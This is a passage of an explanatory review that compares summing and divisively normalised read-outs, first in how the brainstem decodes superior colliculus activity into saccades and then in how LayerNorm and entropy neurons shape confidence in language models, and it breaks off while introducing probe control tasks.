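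These cells excite burst generators in the brainstem, which drive the motor neurons of the eye muscles. The brainstem is the receiver, and its read-out turns the mound of activity into a movement. An experimenter can silence some of the cells, or stimulate them with a weak current, and measure how the saccade changes. The experimenter doesn't need a separate decoder, because the movement is the output of the brainstem's own read-out.

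### Two formulas for a saccade

Let mᵢ be the preferred vector of cell i and aᵢ its activity. Two models of the read-out have dominated the field. According to vector summation, the saccade S is the sum of the preferred vectors, each weighted by its cell's activity:

S = γ Σ aᵢmᵢ

Here γ is a constant that converts activity into degrees of movement. Vector averaging divides the same sum by the total activity:

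S = Σ aᵢmᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Summing and averaging are the linear and the divisively normalised read-out in two dimensions. Katnani (2012), in *System Level Assessment of Motor Control Through Patterned Microstimulation*, treats them as one formula in which γ is fixed for summing and equal to 1/Σ aᵢ for averaging.

Suppose one site codes a saccade of 10 degrees to the right, (10, 0), and another codes a saccade of 10 degrees upwards, (0, 10). The two sites are equally active, and either would produce its full saccade if it were active alone. Averaging predicts a saccade to (5, 5), while summation predicts one twice as long, to (10, 10). If the activity at both sites halves, both models predict (5, 5). An experimenter who sees the eyes land at (5, 5) therefore can't tell the models apart without knowing how active the sites were.

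The models also differ on what the level of activity encodes. Under summation, it helps encode the size of the movement. Under averaging, it has no effect on size, so it could encode something else, such as the speed of the movement.

Both models had difficulties from the start. As stimulation of a single site gets stronger, saccades get faster and larger, up to a maximum size that depends on the site. Averaging does not predict this increase. Katnani points out that, taken strictly, averaging implies that a single spike from a single cell should produce a full-sized saccade. It is also unclear how fixed connections between the colliculus and the brainstem could carry out the division that averaging requires. Plain summation does not explain why saccades stop getting larger.

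### Silencing part of the map

In 1988, Lee, Rohrer and Sparks tested the two models by injecting a small amount of lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into the colliculus of monkeys. The drug temporarily silenced a small part of the population that is normally active before a saccade.

A row of seven cells that prefer rightward saccades of 7 to 13 degrees, in 1-degree steps, is enough to show what each model predicts. Before any saccade, the cell that prefers that saccade fires 4 units, its two neighbours fire 2 units each and the next two fire 1 unit each. The total is 10 units, so with γ = 1/10 both models give the correct saccade when all the cells work. The table shows the saccades they predict when the 10-degree cell is silent.

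| Target | Averaging | Summation |
|---|---|---|
| 9 degrees | 8.75 | 7 |
| 10 degrees | 10 | 6 |
| 11 degrees | 11.25 | 9 |

Under averaging, a saccade to the silenced location stays accurate because the lost vector equaled the average of the others. Larger saccades become too large, since the silent cell no longer lowers their average, and smaller ones become too small. Under summation, every saccade falls short because each cell in the row contributes some rightward movement, so losing one shortens the total. Changes in direction are less useful for telling the models apart. For example, if the silent cell prefers a saccade slightly above the target, both models predict that the eyes will land too low.

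The results matched averaging. According to the summary in Goossens and Van Opstal's *Dynamic Ensemble Coding of Saccades in the Monkey Superior Colliculus* (2006), saccades to the location coded by the injected site remained accurate, while saccades to surrounding locations deviated away from it. Saccades coded in front of the injected site were too small, and those coded behind it were too large. The overshoots are the hardest of these results to explain by plain summation.

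The saccades also became slower. Neither formula includes speed, but the slowing suggests that the brainstem responds to the level of activity as well as to its position on the map. Some supporters of averaging therefore proposed that the average sets the saccade's size, while the firing rate sets its speed by changing how strongly the burst generators respond. In that version, the division used to compute the average removes the effect of gain on size but not on speed.

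### Stimulating two sites at once

The second main line of evidence for averaging is older. When an experimenter stimulates two sites strongly and simultaneously, the eyes make one saccade, which lands near a weighted average of the two that the sites produce separately. But "averaging" can refer to two different computations here, because the map is distorted. It gives far more space to small saccades than to large ones. If u is the distance in millimetres from the front of the map and v the distance to the side, the horizontal and vertical parts of the saccade that a site codes are

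H = A·exp(u/B)·cos(v/C) − A  and  V = A·exp(u/B)·sin(v/C)

with A = 3 degrees, B = 1.4 mm and C = 1.8 mm. Along the midline of the map, where v = 0, a site 1.4 mm from the front codes a saccade of about 5 degrees, and a site twice as far back codes one of about 19 degrees.

The brainstem might convert each cell's position into a saccade and then average the saccades, or it might find the centre of the activity on the map and then convert that one position. Katnani and Gandhi (2011), in *Order of operations for decoding superior colliculus activity for saccade generation*, simulated both and found almost no difference for a single target, but a clear one for two targets. If sites for (15, 15) and (15, −15) are equally active, averaging the saccades gives (15, 0), which is 15 degrees to the right. Averaging the positions on the map gives a saccade of about 20 degrees to the right, because the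 two sites have the same u and opposite v. As one site becomes more active than the other, the average of the saccades moves along a straight line between the two targets, whereas the saccade for the average position moves along a curve.

Katnani and Gandhi tested these predictions at 26 pairs of sites in three monkeys. They kept the stimulation at one site constant and varied the current or the pulse frequency at the other, then did the reverse. The endpoints lay close to straight lines in visual space. Significant curvature appeared only when they converted the endpoints back into positions on the map. The conversion into saccades therefore seems to happen before the signals from the two sites are combined. This agrees qualitatively with the anatomy, since cells further back in the map make more connections with the burst generator for horizontal movements. However, the increase is not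 the exponential one the formula requires.

Katnani and Gandhi compared two forms of averaging, so their experiment does not decide between averaging and summation. They note that summation also converts each cell's position into a vector first, and that it can produce much the same endpoints if the two sites interact within the colliculus. They also warn that strong stimulation may make the cells fire too fast for such interactions to occur normally.

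### Summation with a stopping rule

Goossens and Van Opstal revived summation by applying it to individual spikes. In their model, every spike from cell i adds a small fixed vector eᵢ to the intended movement. If nᵢ(t) is the number of spikes that the cell has fired by time t, the intended displacement of the eye is

E(t) = Σ nᵢ(t)eᵢ.

A lower firing rate slows the movement, but if the cells fire for longer, the eye still travels the same distance. The model predicts that a cell that fires 20 spikes during a 10-degree saccade will have fired about 10 of them by the time the eye has moved 5 degrees, whether the eye moves fast or slowly.

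To test this, Goossens and Van Opstal directed a brief puff of air at monkeys' eyes just as the monkeys began a saccade to a remembered target in the dark. The resulting blinks made the saccades slow and strongly curved, but the eyes still reached the target. Across the 25 collicular cells recorded, firing rates fell and bursts lasted longer, but the number of spikes hardly changed. The running count of spikes also followed the eye's progress along the straight line to the target, with an average correlation of 0.79 for normal saccades and 0.76 for perturbed ones.

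Goossens and Van Opstal then used recordings from 139 cells to reconstruct normal saccades. They summed the spikes and passed the result to a linear model of the brainstem, with five adjustable values that they fitted to nine saccades. The model's saccades were still straight and had a realistic relation between size and peak speed. Researchers had usually attributed that relation to a nonlinearity in the brainstem, but in this reconstruction it came from the firing of the collicular cells.

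The reconstruction shows that a linear read-out would be sufficient for normal saccades, but not that the brainstem uses one. The blink experiment is more informative, because a strict averaging model does not predict a constant spike count. But it does not rule out the version of averaging in which the firing rate sets the eye's speed. If the eye moves more slowly whenever the cells fire more slowly, a saccade of a given size will still take about the same number of spikes.

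Plain summation still could not account for the lidocaine results. Goossens and Van Opstal therefore also assumed that a saccade stops once the whole population has fired a fixed number of spikes, N. When they removed a patch 1 mm wide from the recorded activity, the simulated saccades had the same pattern of errors as the real ones and were also slower.

The algebra shows why this works. If each cell's share of the activity stays constant during the saccade, cell i has fired N·aᵢ/Σ aⱼ spikes when the movement stops. The final displacement is then

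E = Σ aᵢ(N·eᵢ) / Σ aᵢ,

which is the averaging formula with preferred vectors mᵢ = N·eᵢ. In the row of cells above, silencing the 10-degree cell reduces the activity for a 10-degree saccade from 10 units to 6. The eye moves at 60% of its normal speed but continues for 1.67 times as long, so it still lands at 10 degrees. At each moment the read-out is a sum, but over the whole movement it is normalised, and the division consists in changing how long the movement lasts.

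The stopping rule requires cells that can keep firing when the movement takes longer, and many collicular cells do fire for tens of milliseconds after a normal saccade. The rule also implies that a large injection should make saccades fall short, because the remaining cells never reach the required count. Goossens and Van Opstal cite such shortfalls after injections of muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. They suggest that a pathway through the cerebellum might do the counting, but they did not test this.

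A single fixed count for all saccades also requires the total number of spikes to be about the same everywhere on the map. Goossens and Van Opstal found no systematic differences across the map in how many spikes cells fired for their preferred saccades or how broadly they were tuned. But Hafed (2025), in *Superior colliculus peri-saccadic field potentials are dominated by a visual sensory preference*, describes saccade-related bursts as weaker in the part of the map for the upper visual field. The brainstem might then need a different count for upward saccades. Goossens and Van Opstal already suppose that the count can change when the system adapts.

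### Weak stimulation at two sites

If a read-out sums activity until it reaches a limit, strong stimulation at two sites produces a movement that resembles an average, because the limit stops the movement. When the stimulation is too weak for the limit to matter, the movements from the two sites should add up, which plain averaging does not predict.

Katnani, Van Opstal and Gandhi carried out this test in *A test of spatial temporal decoding mechanisms in the superior colliculus* (2012). According to Katnani's account, they stimulated 30 pairs of sites in two monkeys, first strongly and then with a lower current or frequency. The weaker stimulation reliably produced smaller saccades from each site, which suggests that it was below the limit. But when they stimulated both sites weakly together, the saccade was still close to a weighted average of the two small saccades.

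In one pair, weak stimulation of each site alone produced saccades of 10.1 and 10.4 degrees, and stimulation of both together produced one of 7.5 degrees. The directions of the two saccades in a pair never differed by more than about 100 degrees, so the sum for this pair would have been at least 13 degrees long. The result was similar when the researchers combined stimulation of one site with a natural saccade to a visual target coded elsewhere on the map.

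Neither simple model explains all of these results. Averaging does not explain why weak stimulation of one site produces a smaller saccade, and summation with a limit does not explain why the effects of stimulating two sites weakly do not add. Katnani and colleagues concluded that the simplest version of summation with a limit is incomplete, and proposed adding interactions between cells within the colliculus.

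### Interactions inside the map

Collicular cells tend to excite their neighbours and inhibit cells further away, so when an experimenter stimulates two distant sites, each may reduce the activity of the other. In the example with one site for 10 degrees right and another for 10 degrees up, if the activity at each site fell by half, summation would predict (5, 5), the same as averaging. In their simulations, Katnani and Gandhi assumed a reduction of 40%, which they took from recordings during saccades to two simultaneous targets. With that reduction, summation predicts (6, 6), which is much closer to the average than to the full sum of (10, 10).

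The lidocaine experiment has the same weakness, because silencing a few cells also removes their influence on others and so may change the remaining activity. Katnani describes a model from 2002 in which silencing part of the map shifted the centre of the remaining activity, so that even a plain sum produced the endpoints that averaging predicts.

An electrode's effect on the map is also uncertain. In *Microstimulation in a spiking neural network model of the midbrain superior colliculus* (Kasap and van Opstal, 2019), the current directly activates only cells close to the tip, and these cells recruit a much larger population through their connections. The activity that reaches the brainstem therefore depends mostly on the map's own connections, which would explain why a crude train of electrical pulses can produce a saccade that looks natural. *Double Stimulation in a Spiking Neural Network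 Model* (Kasap and van Opstal, 2018), which models two electrodes in the same way, found that stimulating two sites led to saccades close to a weighted average, although the model's brainstem only added up the effects of the spikes.

The network does something like the division before the activity leaves the colliculus. Wang (2016) notes that researchers have modelled the competition between collicular cells with weighted averaging and divisive normalisation. The same averaged saccade could therefore occur because the read-out normalises activity that the stimulation left independent at the two sites, or because a linear read-out receives activity that the map has already normalised. Recording the movement alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

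Perturbation gives better evidence about the brain's own read-out than a decoder fitted to recordings, because it shows that the activity affects the movement. But each of these experiments tests a formula for the read-out together with an assumption about how the perturbation changed the activity. If an experimenter silences one cell and assumes that the others fire as before, a result that seems to contradict summation may only show that the other cells' firing changed too.

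Recordings across the map can remove some of this uncertainty. In the early 1990s, several researchers proposed that the mound of activity moves towards the front of the map during a saccade, and that the saccade ends when the mound gets there. If so, no fixed pattern of activity would specify the saccade, and the formulas for summation and averaging would have to be reinterpreted. Goossens and Van Opstal's reconstruction showed the mound staying in one place, and *Orienting Gaze Toward a Visual Target* reports that researchers largely abandoned the proposal after other studies failed to confirm it. Mapping the activity produced by two electrodes just as thoroughly would show how far summation can explain the averaged saccades.

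### Spikes with variable effects

More recent experiments have tested whether each spike has a fixed effect, as Goossens and Van Opstal proposed. The frontal eye field, a cortical area involved in eye movements, sends signals to the colliculus and also to the brainstem by a route that bypasses the colliculus. In *Frontal eye field inactivation alters the readout of superior colliculus activity*, Peel, Dash and colleagues temporarily inactivated this area and compared saccades of the same size and direction with and without inactivation.

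Collicular cells fired fewer spikes for the same saccades while the frontal eye field was inactive, and the difference was larger in more cognitively demanding tasks. If a cell fires 17 spikes instead of 20 for the same movement, summation requires each spike to contribute about 18% more. Peel and colleagues therefore proposed that inactivation increases the gain of the read-out, perhaps because the frontal eye field normally affects the excitability of the burst generators through its direct route. The spike count at which a saccade stops would then have to change too.

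Averaging is consistent with a lower spike count because it makes the size of an eye movement independent of the total, but by itself it does not explain why the count falls or why the fall depends on the task. Under either model, the result implies that recordings from the colliculus alone cannot determine the read-out. A researcher who measured the effect of one spike in a simple task might get a different value in a harder one.

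Buonocore, Tian and colleagues, in *Instantaneous movement-unrelated midbrain activity modifies ongoing eye movements*, asked what happens when spikes unrelated to a saccade occur during it. They showed monkeys a visual stimulus at about the time of a microsaccade, a tiny movement the eyes make while fixating a point. The stimulus activated cells elsewhere on the map. The more spikes these cells fired during the microsaccade, the larger it became. In a second experiment, a few pulses of stimulation during larger saccades also altered the movement.

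This is strong evidence that the brainstem does not ignore activity outside the mound for the current saccade, but weaker evidence about how it combines that activity with the activity in the mound. Suppose that 100 spikes produce a microsaccade of 0.2 degrees, and that a visual stimulus adds 5 spikes at a site for saccades of 4 degrees in the same direction. Summation predicts a movement of 0.2 + 5 × 4/100 = 0.40 degrees, and averaging predicts (100 × 0.2 + 5 × 4)/105 = 0.38 degrees. The predictions are close because averaging divides by the total number of spikes, which rises only from 100 to 105. One of the journal's reviewers, Terrence Stanford, likewise pointed out that either model might account for the results with electrical stimulation.

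The effect of distance is harder to reconcile with either formula. If the 5 extra spikes came from a site for 8 degrees, the two predictions would rise to 0.60 and 0.57 degrees. Buonocore and colleagues found instead that activity at more distant sites had weaker effects. One reviewer regarded this as a challenge to averaging. It equally challenges summation with fixed vectors that grow with distance.

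The reviewers also asked whether the visual activity, through connections within the map, had changed the firing of the cells that drive the microsaccade. Buonocore and colleagues responded with recordings showing that these cells still fired a burst. In a further round of review before acceptance, the reviewers objected that the new figures did not show whether the burst had become weaker. Without that information, one cannot tell from the size of the movement how much each added spike contributes.

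*Much higher covariation with foveation timing by superior colliculus* (2026) cites evidence that single spikes from collicular cells can modify or even trigger eye movements. The level of activity therefore matters more than it does in early averaging models. But plain summation does not fit the silencing and stimulation experiments either, and the versions that do fit add a limit, a stopping rule or competition within the map. Researchers now disagree mainly about whether normalisation happens within the colliculus, in the brainstem or through the timing of when the movement ends.

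*A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum* offers another way to measure the read-out. It examined Purkinje cells, the output cells of the cerebellar cortex, which fire ordinary "simple" spikes and occasional "complex" ones. A complex spike briefly suppresses a cell's simple spikes, which naturally perturbs the cell's output. The study assigned each cell a vector based on the direction of the resulting force on the eyes, instead of fitting the vectors to the relation between firing rates and saccades. It then added these vectors, weighted by the cells' firing rates. This method measures the weights of a linear read-out independently of the movements the read-out is meant to explain, but it still assumes that the vectors are added rather than averaged.

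## Language models whose own read-out divides

Physiologists had to infer from eye movements how the brainstem reads the superior colliculus. In a language model, researchers can look up every weight of the read-out, hold part of it fixed during a prediction, or replace it and train the model further. Most language models divide their final vector by its size before turning it into a prediction, so researchers can test directly what the division does.

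### From the residual stream to a prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens to this vector. Between the layers of attention heads are multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, each with thousands of hidden units called neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed output vector, multiplied by its current activity. The final vector is therefore the sum of all the components' contributions. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, this vector has 768 entries.

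Three operations turn the final vector x into a prediction of the next token. LayerNorm subtracts the mean m of the entries and divides the result by their standard deviation s. The unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights wₜ for each token t in the vocabulary, then computes a weighted sum for each token. The result is the token's score, or logit:

zₜ = wₜ · (x − m) / s + bₜ

LayerNorm also has learned weights and constants of its own, but these are the same for every input, so they can be included in wₜ and bₜ. Finally, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

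pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zᵤ)

where the sum covers all tokens u. Only differences between scores matter here, since adding the same amount to every score changes nothing.

Up to the softmax, this is a divisively normalised read-out that uses the standard deviation as its measure of size. A small example uses four-entry vectors and two tokens, A and B. The weights for A are (√2, −√2, 0, 0) and those for B are all zero, so B always scores 0. The unembedding gives no weight to the last two entries. The table compares this read-out with a linear one that always divides by 0.71, the standard deviation of the first vector.

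| Final vector | Standard deviation | Score of A, own divisor | Probability of A | Score of A, fixed divisor | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 4 | 98% | 4 | 98% |
| (2, −2, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 4 | 98% | 8 | 99.97% |
| (1, −1, 1.73, −1.73) | 1.41 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

The second and third vectors are both twice as long as the first. Doubling every entry affects only the linear read-out, while doubling the length through the ignored entries affects only the read-out that divides, because the divisor grows and the weighted sum stays the same. With more tokens, the larger divisor would shrink all the scores by the same factor, making the model less confident. The tokens would keep the same ranking unless differences between the constants bₜ changed it.

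Confidence in such a model can therefore depend on the share of the final vector's length that lies in directions the unembedding ignores, but not on the length itself. That share is set by the relative sizes of the vector's components. The same would hold for Orhan and Ma's gain-dependent tasks if their output were normalised.

### Attributing a score to its sources

Researchers often want to know which components raised a particular token's score. Direct logit attribution is a method for this that treats the divisor s as a constant. Because the final vector is a sum of the components' contributions, each score is then also a sum, with one term per component. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) uses this decomposition for models with RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that divides by the root mean square of the entries without first subtracting their mean.

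But the divisor depends on all the components. Suppose that one component contributes (1, −1, 0, 0) to the third vector in the table and another contributes (0, 0, 1.73, −1.73). Fixing s at 1.41 attributes A's whole score of 2 to the first component and none to the second. These attributions add up to the correct score, but removing the second component would raise the score from 2 to 4, so its true effect is −2, all of it through the divisor.

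Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how large this error is in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each attention head's output from the final vector, recomputed the divisor, and recorded how the score of the correct next token changed. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, direct logit attribution differed from the true effect by 49% of the effect's average size (95% interval: 30% to 66%).

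### Neurons that act through the divisor

Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 have large output weights but hardly change any token's score relative to the others. This is odd because training penalises large weights, which should shrink those that do nothing useful. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons (also called confidence neurons) after finding that they affect the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over tokens.

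Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained how these neurons work. They first applied a singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix. This finds a set of perpendicular directions for the final vector and the factor by which the matrix amplifies each one. In GPT-2 Small, these factors, the singular values, drop almost to zero after about the 755th of the 768 directions. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the remaining dozen or so directions, so they lengthen the vector with little direct effect on the scores, like the component that contributed (0, 0, 1.73, −1.73) in the miniature model.

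To test whether the divisor was responsible, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average over many texts, which is called mean ablation. They did this once with LayerNorm working normally, to measure the neuron's total effect on the model's loss, and once with the divisor frozen at its original value, to measure only the direct effect. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

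The miniature model shows how the two ablations differ. Suppose the component in the ignored directions is a single neuron whose average activity is zero. Ablating this neuron raises the probability of A from 88% to 98% when LayerNorm works normally, but leaves it at 88% when the divisor is frozen at 1.41.

Stolfo and colleagues ran both ablations on 25,600 tokens of web text for six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the effect for the entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction.

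Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The divisor accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect must reach the scores directly. They suspect that differences in architecture and training are responsible. One candidate is dropout, which randomly sets entries to zero during training. When they compared two small Pythia models that were otherwise identical, the one trained with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the last ten or so.

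Lowering confidence can be useful even if it leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. In the miniature model, lowering the score of A from 4 to 2 raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.13 if A is correct, but reduces it from 4.02 to 2.13 if B is correct. The change lowers the average loss if the model is wrong in more than about 5% of such cases. One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to have a similar effect. Stolfo and colleagues found that it slightly raised the loss on correct predictions and prevented large losses on confident mistakes.

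The same neuron becomes more active when a passage repeats, which is when the model is usually very sure of the next token. Stolfo and colleagues showed the model 100 tokens of text twice in a row. When they kept the neuron from exceeding its average activity from the first pass, the entropy of the model's predictions during the second pass fell by up to 70%. For phrases that repeat naturally on web pages, it fell by up to 20%. Disabling the most important of the attention heads that detect repetition greatly reduced the neuron's activity, so the signal comes at least partly from those heads.

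Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change confidence without relying on the divisor. These neurons raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text, which moves the prediction towards or away from overall token frequencies. Because they act through the weighted sum itself, a linear read-out could use them just as well.

### GPT-2 without the division

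Baroni and colleagues removed the division from GPT-2 models, which apply LayerNorm before every attention and MLP layer and before the unembedding. They replaced each standard deviation with a constant, its average at the time of replacement, and continued to train the models. Replacing all the divisors at once ruined the models, so they replaced them one by one, ending with the one before the unembedding. They also added a penalty that encouraged the final vectors of different tokens to have similar standard deviations. As controls, they trained other copies for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place.

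This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On held-out text of the kind used for the extra training, the models without LayerNorm had a loss only 0.01 to 0.07 higher than the controls. Further training did not close the gap.

The error of direct logit attribution in GPT-2 Small fell from 49% to exactly zero. This was guaranteed, because the contributions to a score add up once the divisor is constant. In the control copy the error was 58%, so the extra training alone did not reduce it.

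In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues identified the same three leading entropy neurons in the original model, the control and the model without LayerNorm. Without LayerNorm, these neurons still had large output weights and still wrote mostly into directions that the unembedding ignored. In the original model, ablating all three lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% while changing the loss by only about 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, ablating them changed neither, because the new read-out no longer responded to the length they added.

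In Orhan and Ma's networks, by contrast, retraining with a different read-out changed which feature of the hidden activity varied with uncertainty. Baroni and colleagues started from trained models and continued training only briefly, which may be why so much of the old structure survived. Some activity did change. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream for the first token of a text grows to a length of about 3,600, almost ten times that of other tokens. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500. The penalty encouraged this change, but Baroni and colleagues also saw it in experiments without the penalty. A very long vector does little harm when the next stage divides by its length, but it can cause instability when the divisor is fixed.

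### How much of the overconfidence the neurons explain

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the expected calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues report an error of 0.0019 for the original model, with a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.020. Because 0.0019 lies outside that interval, it is probably a misprint for 0.019, in which case the error nearly doubled.

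Losing the three entropy neurons can explain only part of this change. Entropy fell by about 12%, whereas ablating the three neurons in the original model lowered it by just over 3%. Other entropy neurons and the extra training may also have contributed. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the control copy lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 2%. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the attention and MLP layers also became worse at expressing uncertainty, because their inputs now varied more in size.

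GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four models, fits the pattern less well. Its entropy was 2.40 in the original, 2.36 in the control and 2.38 without LayerNorm, so removing the division did not make it more confident than training alone did. Baroni and colleagues report that ablating the three leading entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 XL changed its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. The evidence that these neurons lower confidence through the divisor is therefore strongest for GPT-2 Small and Medium.

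On a broader collection of texts, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. Three of the 10,000 samples caused almost all of the increase. They contained characters, such as tabs, that the additional training data lacked, and the loss on some tokens reached millions. The fixed divisor is a likely reason. LayerNorm limits how large a score can become by giving every vector the same length before the unembedding. A constant divisor sets no such limit, so an unusually long vector can produce extreme confidence in the wrong token.

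Removing LayerNorm did not make every method of analysis more accurate. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one prompt but substitutes an activation recorded on another, to see whether the answer changes. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that estimates the effects of many substitutions from the model's gradients. A gradient treats the model as linear near its current state, so researchers had suspected that LayerNorm, which is nonlinear, caused much of the approximation's error. But in tests with 480 prompts, attribution patching was no more accurate in GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm. The model's other nonlinear operations probably cause the error.

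Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The version published at a 2026 conference, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance. This fits the evidence better, given the models' overconfidence and the small but persistent gap in loss. All the models were also trained with LayerNorm before it was removed.

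In *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) remove normalisation during training instead. They start with ordinary LayerNorm or RMSNorm and gradually replace it with fixed linear maps. They focus on normalisation inside the transformer's layers, so their results are less relevant to neurons that act through the final divisor.

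### Entropy neurons in newer models

Many newer models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. The mechanism still works, because a component in an ignored direction still increases the divisor. Stolfo and colleagues found a strong effect in LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. But the neurons' output weights may differ between models. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, among other models. Those in Llama-3-8B had smaller output weights than most neurons, whereas researchers had found the ones in GPT-2 partly by their large weights.

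Tighidet and colleagues gave language models a false statement, for example that Paris is the capital of Italy, followed by the same sentence without its last word. A model could copy the false answer, give the one it had learned in training, or give another answer. After they ablated about ten entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, the model copied the false answer on 6.2% of the prompts where it had previously given another answer, compared with 0.2% on average after ablating random neurons. Where the model had previously given the correct answer learned in training, it switched to copying no more often than after ablating random neurons.

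The divisor cannot have caused these changes. Tighidet and colleagues always took the highest-scoring token as the model's answer. Llama models add no constants to the scores, so changing the divisor multiplies every score by the same factor and doesn't change which token scores highest. Ablating the neurons must therefore have changed some tokens' scores relative to others, although the neurons write mostly into directions that the unembedding supposedly ignores.

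Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, offers a possible explanation. A direction counts as ignored if it hardly moves the scores of the whole vocabulary. The prediction, however, depends mostly on the few tokens that are plausible in the context. Let δₜ be the change in the score of token t, and V the number of tokens. The distance that the scores move, D, and the approximate change in the prediction, F, are then sums over the same pairs of tokens with different weights:

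D = (1/V) Σ (δₜ − δᵤ)²  and  F = ½ Σ pₜpᵤ(δₜ − δᵤ)²

D counts all pairs equally, and almost all of them involve unlikely tokens. F gives most weight to pairs in which both tokens are likely. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 50% each. Raising the score of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. Making the same change to the scores of two very unlikely tokens gives the same D but barely changes the prediction.

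Xu tested ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, by changing the final vector within the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. He compared these changes with random changes of the same length, keeping the divisor fixed. The changes in the weakest directions moved the scores less than the random ones did, but on average they changed the prediction several times as much. The weakest directions carried a large share of the difference between the two most likely tokens.

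Individual results varied a lot around the average. In most models, the changes in the weakest directions altered the prediction more than the random ones in only about half to two thirds of the texts. Xu's band of directions is also wider than the bottom 1% that Stolfo and colleagues used for most models, so the result may not apply equally to the directions that entropy neurons use most. Still, the result shows that a neuron can write into weakly amplified directions and affect the choice of token without changing the divisor. This may partly explain why the divisor accounted for less than half of the neurons' effect in Pythia.

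Entropy neurons also do not seem to explain how training models to follow instructions makes them more or less confident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after this training, with similar output weights, and concluded that they cannot account for the change in confidence. However, the comparison relies on weights, and a neuron with unchanged output weights can still be more active after training. The models without LayerNorm also show that similar weights can have very different effects. Finally, the search considered only neurons with large output weights, so it could have missed neurons like those in Llama-3-8B.

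### Division before the final layer

The attention and MLP layers also read from the residual stream, before the unembedding does. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that RMSNorm normalises the inputs to these layers too in nearly all the open models it examined. The layers therefore have no direct information about the length of the vector they add to, even when it is so long that their contribution may be too small to matter.

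The same work considers whether layers tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added because they cannot read the length of the residual stream. The evidence suggests that this is not the main cause, because models that normalise differently show the same tendency. Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each layer, which should make the length of the residual stream more predictable, yet the tendency remains.

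OLMo 2 normalises the outputs of its layers instead of their inputs. Its attention layers also normalise the vectors they use to decide which tokens to attend to, but its MLP layers read the residual stream without normalising it. Doubling the residual stream would therefore double the input to an MLP layer in OLMo 2 but leave it unchanged in Llama. If the length of the residual stream tracks some variable, a researcher has to check how the next layer normalises its input before concluding that the layer can use that length.

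## Linear and nonlinear probes of trained networks

Most studies of what a network represents rely on probes, which are decoders fitted by the analyst, and few begin with how the network's next layer reads the activity. To fit a probe, a researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records the activation vector h at some layer for each one, and labels the inputs with the variable of interest, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from h, keeping the network's own weights frozen, and scores it on new inputs.

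A linear probe turns weighted sums of the activations into a probability for each label:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

A common nonlinear probe is a small MLP with a hidden layer of its own:

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where g sets negative values to zero.

A probe that is too weak can miss information that is present. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, mixed two binary variables, a and b, into vectors with 64 entries and fitted probes to tell whether a equals b. A linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing. A probe that could also use squares and products of the entries was always right.

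If a probe is too strong, it can learn the task itself. Suppose the activations reveal only which word the network has just read. A large MLP probe could memorise each word's part of speech during training and then label nouns and verbs very well, even if the network had not sorted words by grammar.

### Random labels, strong probes and short codes

Researchers proposed three remedies in 2019 and 2020. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang fitted probes to ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector, to predict the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's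 selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
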